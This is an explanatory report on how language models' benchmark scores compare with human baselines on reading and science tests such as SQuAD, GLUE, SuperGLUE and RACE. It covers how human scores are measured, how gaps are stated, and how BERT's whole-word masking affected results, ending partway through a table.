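# The gap between language models and human scores on reading and science benchmarks, and how fast it closes

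## What a benchmark, a human score and a gap are

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce or analyse text. Researchers compare them mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. Many reading and science benchmarks also come with a human score, the score that some group of people got on the questions. Companies, journalists and researchers often treat the gap between the best model's score and the human score as a measure of how far models still are from human ability.

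In January 2018, that gap closed on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a widely used reading test. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44, compared with the human score of 82.304, and a Microsoft model scored 82.65 the same month. Alizila's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, Alibaba's own account, quotes the company's chief scientist for language processing on "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension". Fortune ran the story as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). An article in The Verge, which downes.ca reproduces, cites the headline "Robots can now read better than humans, putting millions of jobs at risk".

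Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) answered no, though a reader of that coverage could easily conclude that machines had caught up with people at reading, and that a test had measured it to two decimal places. The same situation has come up many times since. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found the best systems above the human score on six of the eight language benchmarks it compared. The question throughout this report is how much follows from such a result, and the answer depends first on what the system's score and the human score are.

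### Training, development and test sets

A benchmark of this kind usually has three parts. The training set contains questions and answers from which the model learns. The development set also has answers, but developers use it to check and adjust the model as they build it. The final score comes from the test set. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) randomly divides 536 Wikipedia articles, with 80% for training and 10% for each of the other two parts. Each article is assigned whole to one part, so the test set contains only articles that the model has not seen in the other two.

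SQuAD 1.1, the version used to test Alibaba's model, has 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions. Only the test questions counted toward the model's score, although Fortune reported that it answered more than 100,000 questions, which is the size of the whole dataset. On that test, Alibaba's lead of 0.136 points over the human score equals 13 questions, and Microsoft's lead equals 33.

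Stanford University keeps the test questions secret. A team submits its model, Stanford runs it, and the result goes on the leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their benchmark score. The human score is listed at the top without a rank. Many of the entries below it are ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Both of the January 2018 entries were ensembles. Alibaba's single model, dated 13 January on the leaderboard, scored 80.436, below the human score.

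### Reading tests and knowledge tests

SQuAD 1.1 is a reading test in which the solver gets a passage and a question. Every answer is a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of the passage. For example, one passage explains that precipitation is water that "falls under gravity". When asked what causes precipitation to fall, the solver has to mark the word "gravity". The test lists no options, but the number of possible spans is finite, and a passage of 100 words contains 5,050 of them. The solver also knows that one of them is right, so it can pick the span that looks most likely without checking whether the passage supports it.

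SQuAD 2.0 removes that guarantee. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. They paid online workers to write the questions so that something in the passage looks like an answer. One passage mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty. A careless solver would pick the Bald Eagle Protection Act, when the right response is that there is no answer. The models abstained whenever their estimated probability of "no answer" exceeded a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best score on the development set and kept it for the test set, which is a typical use of a development set.

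Most science tests supply no passage, so the solver needs outside knowledge. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC (unrelated to the puzzle test ARC-AGI), consists of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions written for school exams. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) sorted them into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set. A question went into the Challenge Set only if two simple programs both got it wrong, one that looked up matching text and one that relied on which words tend to occur together. The Challenge Set has 1,119 training, 299 development and 1,172 test questions, by the count in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026). Two months after the headlines about machines that read better than people, leading models from the SQuAD leaderboard did no better on the Challenge Set than random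 guessing, to within statistical error.

GPQA is a much harder test of the same kind. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers.

The chance level of a multiple-choice test is the score that random guessing would earn on average, which is 25% when each question has four options. It affects how a model's score compares with a human score. Suppose people get 65% on a four-option test and a model gets 45%. The model has 69% of the human score, but it is only halfway from the chance level to the human score.

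SQuAD 1.1 has almost no floor of this sort. In the first version of the dataset, random picks among the grammatical phrases of a passage matched the answer key 1.3% of the time. SQuAD 2.0 has a high floor because 4,332 of its 8,862 test questions have no answer, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9%. The best model that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tried scored 66.3, which is closer to that floor than to the human score of 89.5.

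### Exact match and F1

SQuAD reports two scores, because people can mark slightly different words as the answer to the same question. The official scoring script first converts both the solver's answer and the reference answer to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is then 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they are not.

F1 gives an answer partial credit for the words it shares with the reference. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

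Take the reference "Norman dynasty" and the answer "Norman dynasty in England":

- The two differ after tidying, so exact match is 0.
- Two of the four words in the answer occur in the reference, so precision is 2/4.
- Both words of the reference occur in the answer, so recall is 2/2.
- F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67.

"The Norman dynasty" would have scored 1 on both metrics, since the script drops the article. When a question has several reference answers, the script keeps the best result for each metric, so "Norman dynasty in England" would also have scored 1 on both if another worker had marked that phrase. For a question with no answer, abstaining scores 1 on both metrics and any other response scores 0. The published scores are averages over all questions, times 100.

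F1 compares words, not their meaning, so it can give a wrong answer partial credit. "Angevin dynasty" would score 0.5 against the reference "Norman dynasty", though it names the wrong family. Exact match can be too strict, since it gives a correct answer with a superfluous "in England" the same zero as an answer with the wrong century.

In January 2018, whether a model had beaten the human score depended on which of the two measures was used. On exact match, Alibaba's model scored 82.44 and people scored 82.304. On F1, people scored 91.221, Alibaba's model 88.607 and Microsoft's 88.493, so both models were more than two and a half points behind. The two measures together also give a rough idea of how close the misses were. Every exact match has an F1 of 1, so the difference between the two scores comes entirely from answers that missed. Human misses were closer to the correct answer on average,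 with an F1 of about 0.50, compared with about 0.35 for Alibaba's model.

### The human score, the gap and the crossing

A human score is the score that a particular group of people got on a benchmark under particular conditions. Other groups can get different scores, sometimes very different ones. On GPQA, experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports, while skilled people from outside the field got 34% with free use of the web. Either score could be labelled "human" on a chart. The score also depends on how it is measured. SQuAD's creators compared one paid worker's answers with those of other workers and got a human F1 of 90.5 on the development set. *NewsQA* (2016), the paper on a competing reading dataset, used another method and puts human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7. The best published model at the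 time scored 77.8, which was 12.7 points below the first human score and 2.9 below the second.

The gap is the human score minus the best model's score, in percentage points, so it is negative when the model is ahead. The crossing is the date on which the best model's score first exceeds the human score. Each crossing is specific to one metric and one human score. By the leaderboard's dates, the exact-match crossing on SQuAD 1.1 came with Microsoft's entry on 3 January 2018, two days before Alibaba's entry. However, Alibaba dated its own result to 11 January and said that Microsoft's became final a day later, so the order is debatable. The F1 crossing came on 26 September 2018, when another Microsoft system scored 91.677. An entry from earlier that month had fallen short by 0.019 points. On SQuAD 2.0, both metrics crossed on 20 March 2019.

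Teams kept submitting models after model scores passed the human scores. The top two entries on SQuAD 2.0 are now six exact matches apart out of 8,862 questions. Researchers call this kind of crowding near the top saturation.

### Three ways to state a gap

Writers measure the gap between a model and people in at least three ways. The simplest is the difference in points, human score minus model score. The second is the error ratio, (100 − model) / (100 − human), which is 2 when the model makes twice as many errors as people. The third is the share of an earlier gap that a newer model has closed, (new − old) / (human − old).

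The table shows all three for exact match on SQuAD 1.1, calculated from the leaderboard. In the last column, the old score is that of the best entry of August 2016.

| Date and system | EM | Gap in points | Error ratio | Share of August 2016 gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2016, Match-LSTM | 60.474 | 21.8 | 2.23 | 0% |
| 1 November 2016, Dynamic Coattention Networks | 71.625 | 10.7 | 1.60 | 51% |
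| 17 December 2017, r-net | 82.136 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 99% |
| 3 January 2018, r-net+ | 82.650 | −0.3 | 0.98 | 102% |
| 24 July 2021, ANNA | 90.622 | −8.3 | 0.53 | 138% |

In the autumn of 2016 the models closed half the gap in about two months, but in November they still made 60% more errors than people. Which of two advances looks larger also depends on the measure. The best score rose by 11.2 points from August to November 2016 and by only 8.0 from January 2018 to July 2021, but the first rise removed 28% of the model's errors and the second removed 46%.

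The share closed is the easiest of the three to inflate, since it depends on the starting score. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the gap between their own simple statistical model and people had already "more than halved". Their model had an F1 of 51.0, the newer one 70.3 and people 86.8, so the share closed was 54%. If they had started from their cruder word-matching program, which scored 20.0, the share would have been 75%. The share also depends on the human score, which is 91.2 on the leaderboard for version 1.1. If the old model's 51.0 carries over to that version, the share drops to 48%. The measure stops being useful when the best model score is close to the human score. Between 17 December 2017 and 3 January 2018, the best exact-match score rose by half a point, which was 306% of the remaining gap.

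Error ratios have a different weakness, which is that they can count correct answers as errors. Talby's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I* compares a machine score of 89.9 with the human 82.3 and says that machines make "almost half as many errors as humans" (the actual ratio is 0.57). But the SQuAD paper found that when workers' answers didn't match, they mostly differed over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Most of the human "errors" in the ratio therefore came from people who knew the answer but marked a little more or less of the sentence than somebody else did.

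Measuring the gap in points avoids both problems, but it doesn't show how far the scores are from perfect. The model DocQA + ELMo trailed people by 5.4 F1 points on SQuAD 1.1 and by 23.2 on SQuAD 2.0. The gap in points more than quadrupled, while the error ratio only doubled, from 1.6 to 3.2.

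## How the human score on a reading test is measured

The human score on SQuAD that Alibaba's model beat in January 2018 came from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They earned $9 an hour at a suggested pace of five questions every two minutes, or 24 seconds and six cents per question. They saw an article's paragraphs and marked the shortest stretch of text that answered each question, or left the question blank if they found no answer.

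Other benchmarks get their human scores in a similar way, but the details differ enough to change the result. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains almost 98,000 four-option reading questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. GLUE is a set of nine tasks on sentences and pairs of sentences, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nangia and Bowman measured its human score in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). The same year, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues released a successor, *SuperGLUE*, with eight harder tasks. They measured three of the human scores on samples of 100 questions and a fourth on a full test set of 146, and took the other four from earlier papers.

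| Benchmark | Practice | Pay | Questions people answered | How answers became a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Instructions only | $9 an hour | Whole test set, at least 3 answers each | One worker's answer marked against the others |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Instructions only | $10.50 an hour | Whole test set, 4.8 answers each on average | Majority vote |
| RACE | Instructions only | $0.70 or $1.00 per five questions | 500, two workers each | Share of answers that were correct |
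| GLUE | 20 examples | About $17 an hour | 500 for most tasks, five workers each | Majority vote |
| SuperGLUE (three tasks) | Up to 30 examples | $23.75 an hour | 100 per task, five workers each | Majority vote |

### Practice and selection

Practice matters because workers have to learn what the answer key counts as right. On GLUE, workers who got less than 65% of the practice examples right could not continue. Nangia and Bowman meant this only to encourage some effort, since workers could change their answers after seeing the correct ones. Wang and colleagues used a stricter filter for SuperGLUE. They kept only workers who completed at least five practice examples and scored at or above the median, so the human score comes from roughly the better half of the people who tried.

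Models get far more training examples than the human workers do. One GLUE task asks whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, and it comes with 364,000 labelled training pairs. The workers had an F1 of 59.5 on this task, while BigBird, a variant of Google's language model BERT, had 72.7. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels, and they suspected that the workers had not learned the labelling rules.

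Two of their results support this. When they trained BERT on only 500 pairs, its F1 fell from 72.1 to 51.2, well below the workers'. On the pairs where all five workers agreed, which should leave out most cases the instructions didn't settle, the workers' F1 rose to 74.1 and BERT's only to 78.0, so BERT's lead shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9.

### One worker's answer or a vote

Each question in SQuAD's development and test sets has answers from at least three crowdworkers. For version 1.1, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer as the human attempt and the others as the correct answers. This gave models a small advantage, because the scoring script compared a model's answer with all the crowdworkers' answers, one more than the human attempt was compared with.

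Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote in the SQuAD 2.0 paper that the earlier method probably underestimated human performance, and they switched to a majority vote. In a tie, any answer beat "no answer" and a shorter answer beat a longer one. Human exact match rose from 82.3 on version 1.1 to 86.9 on version 2.0, even though about half of the new test consists of trick questions with no answer in the passage. However, workers also had a minute per question instead of 24 seconds, and they couldn't disagree about where an answer ends when there was none, so the scores don't show how much of the rise came from voting.

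A calculation gives an idea of how much a vote can add. Suppose that five people answer a yes/no question independently and that each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.48%.
- Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 40.96%.
- All five are right with probability 0.8⁵ = 32.77%.

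The sum is 94.2%, so the same five people have a human score of 80 or 94, depending on how the researchers combine their answers. That 14-point difference is larger than the 1.3 points by which the best model in July 2019 had passed GLUE's human score (88.4 against 87.1).

In practice, voting raises the score by less than this, because people tend to miss the same questions. If everyone gets the same half of the questions right and has a 60% chance on each of the others, the average is still 80%, but the vote only reaches 84.1%. Voting lowers the score on questions that most people get wrong.

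BoolQ, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each with a passage from Wikipedia. Its human score of 89% is the accuracy of a majority vote among five workers. The average worker could have scored about 74% if the workers' errors were independent, or 89% if they all made the same errors. Another SuperGLUE task, WiC, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its human score of 80% is an average of individual scores between 79% and 82%. SuperGLUE's overall human score of 89.8 therefore combines majority-vote scores with averages of individual scores.

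### How many questions people answer

BoolQ has 3,245 test questions, and its human score of 89% was measured on 100 of them. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.89 × 0.11/100) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 83% to 95%. Declerck and colleagues list the five systems with the best SuperGLUE averages, and their BoolQ scores range from 90.5 to 92.4. All five scores are above the human score but within its 95% interval.

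The same uncertainty can make the human score too high. On COPA, a task of choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, the workers' vote was right on all 100 questions, and the best of the five systems scored 99.4%. But a group whose true score is 97% would get all 100 right about one time in twenty.

A larger sample narrows the interval around a human score. With GLUE's 500 questions, the interval around a score of 89% is 2.7 points either way. On SQuAD 1.1, people answered all 9,533 test questions and scored 82.3. If those questions are treated as a sample of similar questions about other articles, the interval is still 0.8 points either way, which is more than Alibaba's or Microsoft's lead. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the questions come from only 46 articles and questions about the same article have a lot in common. Stanford University gives the human exact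 match on SQuAD 2.0 as 86.831, without an interval, although a single question on that test is worth 0.011 points, more than the last decimal place.

Wang and colleagues also used quick human tests to choose tasks for SuperGLUE. They tested BERT and a group of workers on candidate tasks, and left out several on which BERT beat or nearly matched the workers. On PAWS-Wiki, which tests whether two similarly worded sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and the workers 84%. They acknowledged that their human scores depended on how clear the instructions were and how engaged the workers were. A task was more likely to be left out if its workers happened to do badly, so selection accounts for some of the nearly 20-point gap between people and the best BERT model at SuperGLUE's launch.

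### A measured score and an estimated ceiling

For RACE, Lai and colleagues gave 100 passages with five questions each to Mechanical Turk workers with "master" status, who also had to label the kind of reasoning each question required. The workers got 85.1% on the middle-school questions and 69.4% on the high-school questions, whose passages are about 50% longer. The overall human score is 73.3%, which is close to an average of the two weighted by their share of RACE, most of which comes from high-school exams.

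The researchers doubted that every worker had read the long passages carefully, so they also checked by hand how many questions were unambiguous and had a correct answer. The share was 94.5%, which they called the "ceiling human performance" and in one place just the human performance. This is the score a hypothetical reader would get by answering every valid question correctly and every faulty one incorrectly. Nobody had scored 94.5% on the test. In the abstract, the researchers compare the models' 43% with this ceiling and leave out the workers' 73.3%.

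Whether models have passed people on RACE depends on whether the human score is taken to be the workers' 73.3 or the ceiling of 94.5. In 2023 Declerck and colleagues put the best system almost 20 points above the human score. They must have meant the workers' score, since a system 20 points above 94.5 would score more than 100. Almost 20 points above 73.3 is no more than about 93, which is still below the ceiling.

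### Objections to the human scores

Declerck and colleagues reviewed the procedures behind SQuAD and SuperGLUE and concluded that they make the comparison between people and systems unfair. The most glaring problem, in their view, is that people and systems answer different sets of questions. On WiC, for example, people answered 300 of the 1,400 test questions, while systems answer all of them. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a random sample makes the human score less precise but doesn't favour either side.

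Declerck and colleagues also suggest that low pay may explain some of the poor human results. This is plausible but harder to assess, because none of these studies paid workers different rates for the same task. Workers on ReCoRD, a task about filling in missing names in news stories, earned $3.60 an hour on average and scored 91.7, while workers on BoolQ earned more than six times as much and scored 89.0. On MultiRC, in which people judge possible answers to questions about a paragraph, people got 18.2% wrong, but their pay is unknown.

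Many papers also fail to describe the workers. Without their number, background and training, a reader can't tell what group the human score represents.

The most serious objection is that the benchmarks accept only one answer even where competent readers disagree. One SuperGLUE question gives the statement that most Pacific countries have very few women in parliament, and asks whether it follows that women are poorly represented in parliament. The expected answer is yes. Someone who answers no, because the statement is only about the Pacific, has made a reasonable choice but loses the point. Declerck and colleagues argue that such disagreement often comes from ambiguous wording or differences in people's backgrounds, not only from carelessness. Systems can pick up patterns in the training data that point to the expected answer even when the text doesn't settle it, which a worker who has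 seen 20 examples can hardly do.

Most of these objections suggest that the human scores are too low. But Declerck and colleagues ran no new large-scale human tests, so although they see no real evidence that language models are superhuman, they say "we cannot even claim the opposite", that people are still better.

### What careful readers score

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) had already tested SQuAD 1.1 with better-prepared people in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They pointed out that crowdworkers don't know how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes and never learn how well they are doing. So the graduate students and postdocs among the authors took the test themselves. Each first answered 500 practice questions and checked their answers against the key, then used the same interface as the crowdworkers to answer about 1,000 questions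 from the development set.

The researchers answered development questions themselves and averaged an F1 of 95.1, compared with 91.2 for the crowdworkers and 95.1 for XLNet, the best model in the comparison. XLNet's score is for the test set, but nearly all the models they checked did about equally well on both sets. On new questions about other Wikipedia articles, the researchers scored 92.4 and XLNet scored 92.3.

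If these readers had set the human score, the model that passed the crowdworkers' F1 in September 2018 would have fallen short, since it scored only 91.677. The best model in the comparison had matched these readers' score but not exceeded it.

The authors may have scored 3.9 points higher than the workers without understanding the passages better. Most human misses on SQuAD were disagreements about inessential words, and the authors' 500 practice questions could have taught them which words the key tends to include. Some of the difference may also come from the scoring, since an answer from someone who didn't write the references can match any of them. Miller and colleagues didn't separate these effects from motivation or reading skill. The authors' skill did carry over to other kinds of text. Their F1 was 95.1 on the original questions, 0.1 points lower on New York Times articles and 3.0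 points lower on Amazon reviews, while models lost far more on average.

### Typical, motivated and expert readers

These procedures answer different questions about people, and "human performance" can refer to any of them:

- How well does a typical person do? This calls for a broad sample of people and an average of their individual scores. SQuAD 1.1 comes closest, since it scores single answers. But its creators recruited question writers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with a 97% approval rate, which is hardly a cross-section of the public.
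- How well does a motivated person do? People need practice, feedback and enough time to show this. The 95.1 that Miller and colleagues got on SQuAD is a score of this kind.
- How well does an expert do? On most reading tests it is unclear who the experts would be, but graduate-level science tests use panels of specialists.
- What is the best score that anyone could get? A vote among good readers gives a rough idea, and so does a count of the valid questions, as for RACE.

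One of GLUE's nine tasks has both a crowdworker score and an expert score. The task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the score is the correlation with the answer key, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The crowdworkers' vote scored 66.4. Nangia and Bowman compare this with an earlier study in which five linguistics PhD students voted on 200 sentences and scored 71.3. If the students' score replaced the crowdworkers', GLUE's overall human score would rise by 4.9/9, or about 0.5 points, which is more than a third of the best model's lead over humans in July 2019.

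When a model passes the human score on a reading test, it has usually beaten paid workers who had little or no practice. In other areas of AI, the human opponent is much easier to identify. Declerck and colleagues mention the chess computer Deep Blue, which played Garry Kasparov. Kasparov was world champion, and a win against a typical player would not have made news.

### How researchers report human scores

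Many benchmark creators still don't describe how they measured the human score, so readers can't tell which kind of score it is. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks with questions about images. Only 49 included a human test. Of those, 28 did not state how many people took part, only one stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

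To find out how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues had 153 people answer 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. 100 online participants averaged 66.9% when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. The same participants averaged 81.0% when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the human score from the brief viewing and 6 beat the score from the unlimited viewing.

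No ordinary benchmark would give people only 80 milliseconds, so the full 14-point difference exaggerates the problem. But a more ordinary change, showing the question before the image, also raised people's score from 75.8% to 81.0% when they had unlimited time. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, while participants in the new study scored 60.6% even under the best conditions. This doesn't prove that the published score is wrong, because the participants could not zoom in and the published score comes from the full benchmark in its original format.

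Poor reporting also occurs outside image questions. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues checked 284 language-research papers from 2023 to 2025, in which people judged the quality of generated text, against 20 criteria. They found that researchers often left out information needed to repeat the study. The people in these studies rated text rather than sitting a test, but a human test score also depends on who took part and what they had to do.

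Several researchers have proposed rules for reporting human scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in AI models. It requires developers who use a human score to describe the participants, how they were recruited, the test conditions, the results, and any differences from the test the model took. Developers without a human score must explain why and offer another comparison. The standard covers only what developers disclose, so a badly run human test could still meet it. Kang and colleagues also want reports to include the number of participants per question and how much they agreed. Declerck and colleagues ask benchmark creators to publish every individual answer, so that anyone could calculate both the average person's score and the vote.

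In the 2016 SQuAD paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues describe how they recruited and paid workers, the pace they suggested and the scoring rule. They also explain what most of the human misses were, but they don't give the number of workers or a margin of error.

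## Whole-word masking and how BERT learns from text

The crowdworkers whose answers set GLUE's human score had 20 practice examples per task. BERT had trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles before it got any examples of a task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) calls this first stage pre-training. It needs no labels from people, because the model learns by filling in blanks in the text. In a much shorter second stage, fine-tuning, the model trains on labelled examples of one task, such as SQuAD.

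In May 2019 Google released new versions of BERT that differed from the old ones only in which parts of the training text were blanked out. This change, called whole-word masking, raised one version's F1 on SQuAD 1.1 from just below the human score to 1.6 points above it.

### How BERT represents text

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into word pieces, using a fixed list of 30,000. The list includes common words whole, but the tokenizer splits rarer words into parts. "Flightless" becomes "flight" and "less", and "Johanson" becomes "johan" and "son". Most words stay whole. *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 1.08 pieces per word with a list of this size.

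BERT then turns each piece into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version, BERT-Base, and 1,024 in BERT-Large. This starting vector is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the piece itself, its position, and which of two stretches of text it belongs to. At this stage, the vector for "bank" doesn't show whether the text is about money or a river.

That information comes from the transformer, a network of stacked layers that update the vectors. BERT-Base has 12 layers and BERT-Large has 24. The central operation in each layer is attention. For each piece, the layer computes a score for every piece in the text and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then applies a learned transformation to the vectors of all the pieces, adds up the results in proportion to the weights, and uses the sum to update the vector of the piece it started with. If "river" has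 a weight of 0.6 for "bank", most of what the layer adds to the vector for "bank" comes from "river". A word 300 pieces away can get as much weight as an adjacent word.

The model computes these weights using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than hand-written rules. BERT-Base has 110 million parameters and BERT-Large has 340 million.

### Filling in the blanks

Many earlier language models learned to predict each word from the words before it. They could not use the words after it as well, because in a network with several layers the word to be predicted would then leak into its own prediction. Devlin and colleagues wanted BERT to use the text on both sides, so they hid the pieces that it had to predict. One round of training works like this:

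1. A program selects 15% of the pieces at random, or about 77 in a text of 512 pieces.
2. It replaces 80% of the selected pieces with a mask marker and 10% with random pieces, and leaves 10% as they are. If it selects "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the model usually gets "my dog is" and a blank, but sometimes "my dog is apple" or the original sentence.
3. The text goes through all the layers. At each selected position, the model gives every piece on the list of 30,000 a probability.
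4. The loss at that position is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct piece. The loss is 0.69 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%. A model that gave all 30,000 pieces the same probability would have a loss of 10.3.
5. The training algorithm changes the parameters slightly to lower the average loss over the selected pieces.

BERT went through a million of these rounds, each with about 128,000 pieces of text. In total, it made about 40 passes through the whole collection and 19 billion predictions, which took four days on 64 of Google's specialised chips for BERT-Large. When Devlin and colleagues compared model sizes, a model of BERT-Large's size had an average loss of about 1.17 on new text, which is about the loss of a model that always has to choose between three or four equally likely pieces.

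The replacement rule in step 2 exists because the mask marker never occurs in real tasks, so a model trained only to fill in marked blanks might do worse on them. The rule made little difference to fine-tuned models. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, Devlin and colleagues got 84.2% with the rule and 84.3% when they always used the marker. Wettig, Gao and colleagues later found in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) that always using the marker was better on four of five tasks, by 0.2 to 0.4 points.

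BERT's second pre-training task was to tell whether one stretch of text followed another or came from somewhere else, which it did with 97–98% accuracy. Devlin and colleagues found that dropping this task lowered BERT's F1 score on SQuAD 1.1 by 0.6 points. But in *SpanBERT*, Joshi, Chen and colleagues found that dropping it and training on one long stretch of text instead of two shorter ones raised scores on both versions of SQuAD by 0.7 points. They suspect the shorter stretches had kept BERT from learning connections between distant parts of a text.

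### Blanks inside a word

The original program chose which pieces to hide without regard to the words they belonged to. The README of the google-research/bert code repository (2020) illustrates the problem with a sentence containing the name Philammon, which the tokenizer splits into "phil", "am" and "mon". In the table, ■ stands for a hidden piece.

| Masking | Text |
|---|---|
| None | the man jumped up, put his basket on phil-am-mon's head |
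| Original | ■ man ■ up, put his ■ on phil-■-mon's head |
| Whole-word | the man ■ up, put his basket on ■-■-■'s head |

With the original masking, "phil" and "mon" are still visible, so the model can fill in the piece between them from the spelling alone. Whole-word masking hides all the pieces of a selected word together. The sentence still suggests that the missing word is a name, but to restore "Philammon" the model has to use the surrounding text, where the name may occur again.

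The original program almost never produced such a blank. If it selected "am", it had a 2.25% chance (0.15 × 0.15) of also selecting both "phil" and "mon".

Whole-word masking doesn't hide more text. The program hides four of the 15 pieces in both versions of the example, and the overall rate stays at 15%. The model still predicts each piece separately. Suppose the context leaves two names equally likely, and each consists of three pieces, with none in common. The best the model can do is give each name's piece a probability of 50% in each position. Because its predictions are independent, it gives the correct combination a probability of only 0.5³, or 12.5%.

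Whole-word masking changes the task only for words that are split into pieces. At an average of 1.08 pieces per word, at most 8% of words are split, and they contain at most 15% of all pieces.

### The comparison of May 2019

Google trained two BERT-Large models with whole-word masking. One is uncased, meaning that its tokenizer first lowercases the text and strips accents, and the other keeps capitals and accents. The README compares them with the original models on SQuAD 1.1 and MultiNLI. The last column, calculated from these scores, shows what share of the original model's errors disappeared.

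| Model and measure | Original | Whole-word | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncased, SQuAD F1 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 1.8 | 20% |
| Uncased, SQuAD exact match | 84.3 | 86.7 | 2.4 | 15% |
| Uncased, MultiNLI accuracy | 86.05 | 87.07 | 1.02 | 7% |
| Cased, SQuAD F1 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 1.4 | 16% |
| Cased, SQuAD exact match | 84.8 | 86.7 | 1.9 | 12% |
| Cased, MultiNLI accuracy | 86.09 | 86.46 | 0.37 | 3% |

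The human F1 on SQuAD 1.1 is 91.2, so the original uncased model scored 0.2 points below it and the new one 1.6 points above. The comparison is slightly loose because the human score is for the test set, while the models' scores are probably for the development set. The README doesn't name the set, but the scores are similar to its other BERT-Large scores, which are for the development set. Even so, a change in the program that prepares the blanks moved a model of the same size, trained on the same text, from below the human score to above it.

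According to the README, the models' structure, vocabulary, data and training were otherwise identical. This rules out the usual reasons for a better score, such as more text or a bigger network. But the README mentions no repeated pre-training runs, and chance can produce differences between two models trained in the same way. The README does give a rough idea of the variation from fine-tuning, with the original BERT-Large scoring 90.5 to 91.0 F1 on the recommended settings. The uncased model's gain of 1.8 points is more than three times that range. The improvement of both models on both tasks is further evidence of a real effect, although the cased model's gain of 0.37 points on MultiNLI is small enough to be luck.

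### Why span answers gained more

On SQuAD, whole-word masking removed 12–20% of errors, compared with 3–7% on MultiNLI. The README doesn't explain the difference, but it may come from the form of the answers. For SQuAD, the model has to score every piece of the passage as a possible start or end of the answer. Answers are often names, dates or technical terms, and the tokenizer is more likely to split rare words. If the vector for "mon" mostly reflects the spelling of the name, it doesn't help much in deciding whether Philammon is the person the question is about. For MultiNLI, the model makes one judgement about a pair of sentences from a single vector, and it can often get this right even with a poor representation of one name.

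Another experiment by Devlin and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a version of BERT-Base that could use only the text to the left of each piece. It scored 10.1 F1 points lower on SQuAD than a version that used both sides, but only 1.8 points lower on MultiNLI. SQuAD scores seem to depend much more than MultiNLI scores on the information in each piece's vector.

Joshi and colleagues tested whole-word masking more directly, by training models that differed only in how they chose the blanks. Masking whole words instead of single word pieces raised scores by 0.5 F1 points on SQuAD 2.0 and by 0.8 on both NewsQA and TriviaQA, two other tests with span answers. It lowered scores by 0.4 points on MultiNLI. It also lowered them by 1.1 points on coreference, the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing, even though that task also depends on representing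 spans well.

In this experiment, whole-word masking removed only 3% of the errors on SQuAD 2.0, far from the 20% in Google's comparison. Levine and colleagues also found a small effect on SQuAD 2.0 with models of BERT-Base's size, where F1 rose from 79.3 to 79.7. They then gave the tokenizer shorter lists of pieces, so that it had to split more words:

| Pieces on the list | Pieces per word | F1, single pieces | F1, whole words | Gain |
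|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.08 | 79.3 | 79.7 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 77.8 | 79.5 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 2.06 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 4.8 |

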